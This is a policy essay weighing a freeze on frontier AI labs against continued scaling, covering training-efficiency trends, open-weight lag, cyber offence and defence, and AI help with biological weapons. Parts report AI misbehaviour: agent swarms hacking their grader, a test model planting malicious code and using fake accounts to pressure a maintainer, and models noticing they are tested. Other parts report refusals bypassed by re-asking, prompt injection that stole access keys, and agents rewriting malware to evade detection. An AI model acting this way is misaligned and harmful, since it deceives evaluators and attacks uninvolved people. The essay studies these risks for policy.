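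Tools and new training techniques can improve a model far more than better prompts seem to. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out the answer. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single improvement made after pre-training usually helps as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation.

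These gains have limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled despite an allowance of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.3's progress may also overstate what a frozen frontier model could gain, because Z.ai was behind the leaders and could use methods they had already shown to work, which the developer of the best model cannot do.

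### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues take their figure of a threefold yearly fall in training computation from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and colleagues fitted equations to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models and more data. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly efficiency gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

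*The Price of Progress* (2025) measured what users pay to run models that reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. That price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the part due to better algorithms, the study considered only open models, which removes the effects of competition between sellers, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this result agrees closely with Ho and colleagues' result and with Amodei's guess of about 4. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured the cost of training models, not of running them.

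Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves about 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line, for each level of capability, through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them.

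The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho and colleagues considered only pre-training, while scores on recent tests also reflect post-training and better data. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so a trend line may be based on only a few models, some of them unusual. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index of capability in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less. Methods are unlikely to have improved that much in under seven months. xAI probably used far more computation than it needed, and the figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

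Small developers may benefit less than the averages suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work like this, people with few chips gain the least from them. Distillation partly makes up for that. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation.

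Chips get cheaper more slowly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the operations per second that AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 41% a year.

### What a copy would cost

These rates give a rough price for reproducing a frozen model. If training efficiency improves by a factor a each year and chips by a factor of 1.41, a run that costs C₀ today will cost

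C(t) = C₀ / (1.41 × a)^t

after t years. Pilz and colleagues give a cost of at least $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The table assumes, as a round guess, that the frozen model cost $1 billion.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $350 million | $44 million | $5.5 million |
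| 3-fold (close to Ho and colleagues) | $240 million | $13 million | $730,000 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | $71 million | $350,000 | $1,800 |

The last figure is not credible. Tenfold gains every year for six years would make training a million times more efficient, and Epoch AI itself finds that hard to accept for the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different. The table also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. A freeze might also slow the trend, since the companies it would stop do much of the research. The slower rates fit past experience better. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a gain of about 3.2-fold a year from methods and chips together. Even at the slowest rate in the table, after five years a billion-dollar model would cost roughly what GPT-3 did.

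Most attackers would never train a model, because they could run one that somebody else had released. The price of running a model is also falling fast. UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and performed about as well on short hacking tasks. At advertised prices, the tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Harder tasks still cost much more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If that price fell fivefold a year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, it would be $200 after one year and $8 after three.

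### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag is usually measured as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

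CAISI combines the results of many tests using a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of four months for early 2026, but its hacking index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

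Public benchmarks make open models' lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, on purpose or by accident. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

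A short lag can also hide a wide gap in ability when the frontier has just jumped. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if the models Kimi K3 learned from refused to demonstrate such attacks.

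The gap then narrowed within weeks. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of two closed models that showed an exceptional jump in hacking skill in April. Z.ai and CAISI tested under different conditions, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were three points apart. On this one test, an open-weight developer seems to have matched most of that jump in about four months.

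If the leaders stopped and everyone else carried on, open-weight models would therefore probably match today's best released models within a year. Matching the strongest unreleased models would take longer. These open-weight models would also be harder to police, since users can strip out safeguards and run them unmonitored. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. Users would not necessarily need a data centre, either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

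Theft could remove the lag altogether. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the parameters of Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began sharing them with researchers on request. Llama was leaked, but a thief who broke into a leading company could spread a much stronger model just as quickly.

### What leaders keep, and what a freeze takes away

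Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. They write the performance p of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training, f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations achieve. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. For any fixed performance, the necessary spending then falls, so more people can reach that level. This is the access effect. For any fixed spending, performance rises, and this is the performance effect.

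If a large developer is the first to build a model with a dangerous capability, a medium-sized company can afford to build one a few years later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large developer has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach. Leaders can also widen their advantage by spending more. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

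The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance hits a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves results and latecomers catch up. A freeze on the leading companies would impose a similar ceiling by law. Their performance would stop improving, while everyone else would keep gaining access to the capabilities the leaders already had.

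That matters for defence because Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use their stronger models to protect against weaker ones, for example by finding security holes first. A leader whose models were frozen would gradually lose this advantage, though with more chips it could still run many more copies of an equally good model. Pilz and colleagues think that running more copies could keep defence effective in some fields. They doubt this for biotechnology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model.

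### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a different use for the leaders' head start. She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can use frontier models for defence, but also take ordinary measures such as training power company staff or stockpiling protective equipment.

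Toner argues that a government can follow the frontier by watching only the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to keep a fixed capability, such as help with making smallpox, out of criminal hands, it has to watch more and more people as that capability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that an indefinite effort to stop misusable AI from spreading would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

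Toner still supports some delay. She favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years before equivalent open ones appear, and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, because both lengthen the buffer. She excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues take a similar view of misuse. They think controls on models become less workable as the number of developers grows, and they want society to limit the damage from capabilities that have already spread.

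This strategy's weak point is its short buffer. Four to ten months is very little time to rebuild the computer systems of hospitals and power grids. Developers can extend the buffer, but so far they have added little. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while chosen security partners evaluated the model. Toner accepts that a buffer may prove too short, that several threats may arrive together, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains show how much post-training alone can improve a model.

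### Fewer countdowns or a longer lead

Freezing only the leaders would let followers catch up and would remove the leaders' advantage in defence. Continued scaling would preserve that advantage, but any new dangerous capability would eventually become widely available.

The choice depends on how long society needs to prepare for a new dangerous capability, how long the buffer lasts, and how often such capabilities appear. Suppose these are A, B and n months respectively. If A is longer than B, people are exposed to each capability for A − B months, and on average (A − B)/n capabilities are in circulation without an adequate defence. With invented values of 24 months for preparation, 6 for the buffer and 6 between capabilities, the average is three for as long as scaling continues. Under a freeze, no new capabilities arrive and society catches up after two years. Pacing development so that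 new capabilities appeared every 18 months would lower the average to one.

But scaling may also speed up preparation. If stronger models halved preparation time to 12 months, the average would fall from three to one without any slowdown, and if they cut it to six months, defences would always be ready in time. A freeze gives up any such improvement. If a capability has no workable defence, preparation never ends, and the only protection is not to build the capability or to keep it from spreading.

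A worldwide cap on training computation would also slow the spread of capabilities, because it would bind followers as well as leaders. Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much computation as the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so nobody could legally repeat that run. Without limits on research, however, threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would bring an equally good model under the cap in about 19 months, and tenfold gains in about nine. Scher and colleagues point out that the clusters inspectors need to watch would also shrink threefold each year, until home computers could train dangerous models.

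Limiting research would keep copying much more expensive than limiting chip improvements would. In the $1 billion example, with threefold annual gains in efficiency, a copy would cost $730,000 after five years if both research and chip improvements continued. It would cost about $4 million if only research continued, and about $177 million if only chip improvements did. But the limits on research would have to be broad. Epoch AI thinks that better data may account for much of the measured progress, so a ban that covered only algorithms could miss a large part of it.

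No rule of this kind would recover models that are already public. Users downloaded *GLM-5.3* about 410,000 times in one month. For stronger models that are still private, a research ban would partly answer Toner's objection to non-proliferation, because the number of people able to reproduce them would grow much more slowly. Governments would have to supervise researchers instead, which carries its own risks to freedom. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

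## Cyberattacks: whether stronger models help attackers or defenders

Hacking needs no laboratory or rare materials, so a copied model is useful to criminals as soon as they can run it. Defenders have already spent months using frontier models to secure software. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help criminals exploit it or help the program's developers fix it.

### When better tools favour the defender

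The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it using a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The less an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success against a defender who has spent, say, $1 million on security, the more the balance favours offence. The paper finds that in simple models of hacking and ground invasions, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Some earlier definitions assumed instead that the attacker must always spend the same proportion of what the defender spends.

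Their hacking model concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

S = A × (N − D) / N

zero days. Take 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero days, because the defender has probably found only one of the same ten. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, which is the maximum. At 90 each, the attacker is back to 9, and at 100 there are none left.

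Better tools for finding software flaws strengthen both attackers and defenders, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to help attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours the defender. But programmers also keep introducing new flaws, and defenders would have to find these faster than they appear.

The model counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else, ship it, and get users to install it. Until they do, the flaw stays open, and a published patch can even show attackers where to look, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox. The model is easy to extend. If defenders close only a share p of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the attacker's expected haul becomes

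S = A × (1 − p × D / N).

If both sides put in equal effort, this peaks when each has found N/(2p) flaws. If p is below one half, that number exceeds N, so the peak is never reached and every improvement in the tools both sides use helps the attacker. Better tools can therefore begin to favour defenders only if flaws are repaired quickly.

### What the models of 2026 can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because of the model's hacking skill. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* judged it a step up in a field that was already improving fast. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.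 Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level challenges.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks. It finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that GLM-5.2 could not finish, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and had revised that estimate to 4.7 months by February. Both new models beat even the faster trend, but two models are too few to tell whether the trend has changed.

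The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. The journalist Tom Quinn points out that UK AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. UK AISI's results are therefore better evidence of the risk to a neglected office network than of the risk to a bank.

Tests suggest that the skill carries over from exercises to real software. Anthropic's own researchers report that Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and turned known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an attack that would let a criminal forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's maintainers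 have since patched the flaw.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. He may be right about finding flaws, since Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of them. But models do differ in how well they exploit flaws, and Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models on ExploitBench. If the spring's advance was mainly in exploitation, it helped attackers more than defenders, although a working exploit also helps defenders prove that a flaw is real and urgent.

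### What attackers have done with lesser models

The misuse that Anthropic has caught so far didn't require Mythos. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hackers in the report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic suspects that some of them belonged to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the criminals started with a single stolen token and had full control of a company's cloud systems roughly three hours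 later.

A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to a known state-backed one, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by publishing a way to recognise each new tool, but this kind of automation could let attackers evade recognition with almost no effort.

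Attackers also seem to need less skill and fewer staff than they did. A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates ran agents around the clock on network equipment and collected more than a dozen possible zero days in one month. A French-speaking activist, working alone and accessing AI services only with stolen keys, attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

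Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, and it sees only its own customers. It also doesn't know what the same people would have achieved without AI, so the cases illustrate how AI can help attackers but don't measure how much. A broader sample consists of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

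Attackers could still use all these methods under a freeze. Better patching would not stop many of them either, because most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys. The remedies for stolen credentials, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping logs to detect intruders, are old and don't depend on a stronger model.

### The head start and the backlog

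Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a new capability first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. These defenders' head start was much longer than the two weeks Z.ai allowed its partners before it published GLM-5.3.

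By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

Repair is easiest to track in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded from Anthropic's public dashboard that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. Although the patched share doubled, the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

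Most of the findings have not reached a maintainer. The November dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck in disclosure. It also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down its reports. The dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have released, not those that users have installed, so a flaw counted as patched may still be open on users' systems.

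The security company VulnCheck reads the same records more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, against 629 on the dashboard, with no obvious explanation for the discrepancy. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, according to VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

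VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This is reassuring about those flaws but weak evidence that the backlog is harmless. Flaws usually enter the public catalogue after someone has reported them, and often after a fix exists, so the catalogue leaves out most of those still open.

A more hopeful sign is that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Garrity had predicted that duplicates would increase as others found the same flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe credit the security researcher Eric Rescorla with an old argument against hunting for flaws, which is that attackers would seldom have found the same ones. If people with similar models now tend to find the same flaws, each repair removes one that an attacker was likely to find.

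### Short of tools or short of hands

The argument against a freeze is that attackers would catch up with the current generation of tools while defenders went without the next. Glasswing's record suggests that defenders, at least in open-source software, already find more flaws than they can fix. In the extended model, if defenders find half of all flaws and fix an eighth of those in time, about the share that maintainers have patched, attackers can use 94% of the flaws they find. If a stronger AI model let defenders find 80% of all flaws, that figure would fall only to 90%. If defenders still found half of all flaws but fixed half of those in time, it would fall to 75%.

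Organisations that own their code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. More paid maintainers and reviewers would therefore help now, with or without a new model.

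Stronger models might still ease the shortage of maintainers. A model that made fewer false reports and judged severity better would waste less of maintainers' time, and one that wrote reliable patches could do part of their work. Existing models don't yet write patches reliably. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists a best score of 22.3% on a test of patching security flaws, but it predates Mythos Preview. The Hacker News cites research by two security companies which found that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Easing the shortage is a better argument for continued scaling than finding more flaws, but it applies only if maintainers come to trust the patches enough to skip most of the checking.

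Defenders also have to be allowed to use the tools they need. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for vetted security teams. On 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first request every time. Teams with basic defensive access were still blocked on 46 tasks, while teams allowed to simulate attacks were never blocked and completed 34. Criminals who can't get past these safeguards have to use weaker or open-weight models, and so do honest defenders who never apply for access. Widening access would help those defenders as much during a freeze as without one.

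### Barak's case for defence and who is left out

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers. He starts with why software is insecure. Companies earn money from new features and often bear little of the cost of a break-in, so they spend too little on fixing security flaws. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch the network all night. People also fall for fraudulent messages and misspelled web addresses.

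If AI makes programming almost free, companies would no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. Small organisations could have AI agents install patches and monitor their systems at all hours. In the longer term, Barak hopes widely used programs will be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to do what their specifications require. He concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner, and wants companies and governments to put at least as much effort into speeding up defenders as into blocking attackers.

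Barak's example of TeX supports patience more than it supports new tools. The computer scientist Donald Knuth stopped adding features to this typesetting program in 1990 and has only corrected errors since, and Barak calls the result nearly free of bugs. A freeze on frontier AI would not stop other programmers from adding features. But existing models seem able to do much of what Barak wants for hospitals, such as installing updates and watching for intruders. Formal verification of large programs is more likely to need better models.

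But small organisations may be exposed for years before any of this reaches them. Zhuo and colleagues explain that an attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and a success earns $5,000, each attempt is worth $50 on average. A skilled hacker wouldn't spend a day on a village clinic for that, but an agent that costs $5 per attempt would make a profit overall even though it nearly always fails. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to attack many systems that were never worth a human attacker's time, including old devices and niche web services that almost nobody maintains.

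AI agents that defend a network can also give attackers a way into it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that nobody knows how to completely secure an AI agent that reads material from strangers, because that material can contain hidden instructions. In one example from Anthropic's threat report, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and made it hand over the company's access keys. The same criminal then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. A clinic with an AI agent in charge of its network might be safer overall, but it would also have to protect the agent.

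Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. Barak is describing the end state, so the two views are compatible, but they suggest different things about timing. If the attackers' advantage comes from slow repair and uneven access, adding stronger models now could prolong it, whereas if it comes from a lack of automation, holding those models back could prolong it.

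### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the operations that Anthropic disrupted, a person chose the victims but often left the method to agents. Some criminals told an agent to get whatever data it could with a stolen password, and didn't understand the systems it was searching. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents went further and attacked people and systems unrelated to their task.

The first was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei writes that some agents in the swarm sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and that the agents also tried to hack the program grading their performance. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at his own company, Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a persistent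 botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The other incident happened in July, during a test at UK AISI. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

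Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The decline in attacks might suggest that further development makes agents safer, though some of the improvement may disappear outside a laboratory.

These incidents are hard to classify as either misuse or loss of control. A criminal who gives a swarm of agents a vague order may get a far larger attack than he wanted, and an honest company may launch an attack by accident. A freeze would keep the existing agents in use, with whatever tendencies they have, while alignment researchers tried to correct those tendencies. It would also stop anyone from building a much more capable swarm with the same tendencies.

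### A freeze of one year and of five

For much of a one-year freeze, many criminals would have the same tools as without it, because they rely on open-weight models, which run several months behind the frontier and would still be catching up. The freeze would protect people sooner from dangers that appear at the frontier, such as criminals who use stolen access to the newest models, or stronger swarms that go astray. If the freeze began at the end of 2026, it would cover Amodei's window for the botnet.

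Defenders would lose a year of better tools, but their need for them is limited. Open-source maintainers patched about 90 of the reported flaws a month over the summer and about 115 a month in the autumn, based on Garrity's September count and Anthropic's dashboard. At around 100 a month, they would clear roughly a quarter of the reported backlog in a year. In that time, large companies could repair much of their own code, and many organisations could make their logins more secure. But a year is probably too short to bring p above one half in open-source software, so better tools would still favour attackers there when the next models arrived. On balance, a one-year freeze would probably lower cyber risk somewhat, with most of the benefit coming in its last months and the year after it.

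A five-year freeze would change more. At their present pace, maintainers could patch the whole backlog of reported flaws in that time, though it holds less than a fifth of the flaws that Anthropic's models have probably found already. They would have to work several times faster to patch the rest too, which seems possible with funding and help from existing models. Developers could also check each new program with the best model available before releasing it, and attackers would not soon have a better one. If scaling continues, next year's model may find flaws in code that passes every check this year.

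That advantage would be incomplete, because an attacker who spends more computing time on a program than its developer did can find flaws the developer missed, even with the same model. Rescorla adds that even if models stopped improving today, legitimate and malicious users would keep finding new uses for them, so the threat would keep changing. A five-year freeze would also delay the verified software and reliable automatic repair that Barak hopes for, if those depend on stronger models.

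Over five years, a freeze looks safer for software that someone maintains, provided they make the repairs. An unpatched router or a clinic's old server could be at greater risk than today, because many people would have cheap copies of models like Mythos Preview and the machine would be no better defended. Five years is long enough to replace much of this equipment, but owners who can't afford a security team now may not be able to afford replacements either.

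## Biological weapons: what current models add and what defence needs

A hacker can retry a failed attack within minutes, with only a computer. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain materials, do weeks of laboratory work and release the result without alerting anyone. Barak uses this difference to explain why cyberattacks are common and biological attacks very rare. But a single successful biological attack could kill far more people than any cyberattack has, and defenders can't respond to a new disease with a software update.

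### From knowledge to a weapon

AI could gather knowledge scattered across textbooks and papers, plan an attacker's project, coach a beginner through laboratory work, or help design an organism or toxin that doesn't exist in nature. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, produce enough of the agent and spread it, and a chatbot can only advise on those steps.

Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take an imaginary attacker with a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of completing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of managing the rest. The chance of overall success is

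0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. A model that made the knowledge and the plan certain would raise it to 1 in 500. The attacker would still almost surely fail, although the risk would be ten times higher. Easier early stages might also tempt more people to try.

Attackers also differ in what holds them back. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. Governments and companies may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly can't stop a state programme this way and have to deter it instead. AI developers make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two danger thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a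 known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a group would need to develop a new weapon.

People who doubt that AI matters much here often point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain from doing experiments and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing a failure no manual describes takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year. If so, inexperience protects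 the public only while beginners lack good advice.

### A laboratory trial of beginners

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

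Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most procedures even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (meaning AI hindered people) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

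The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out some difficulties an attacker would face, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

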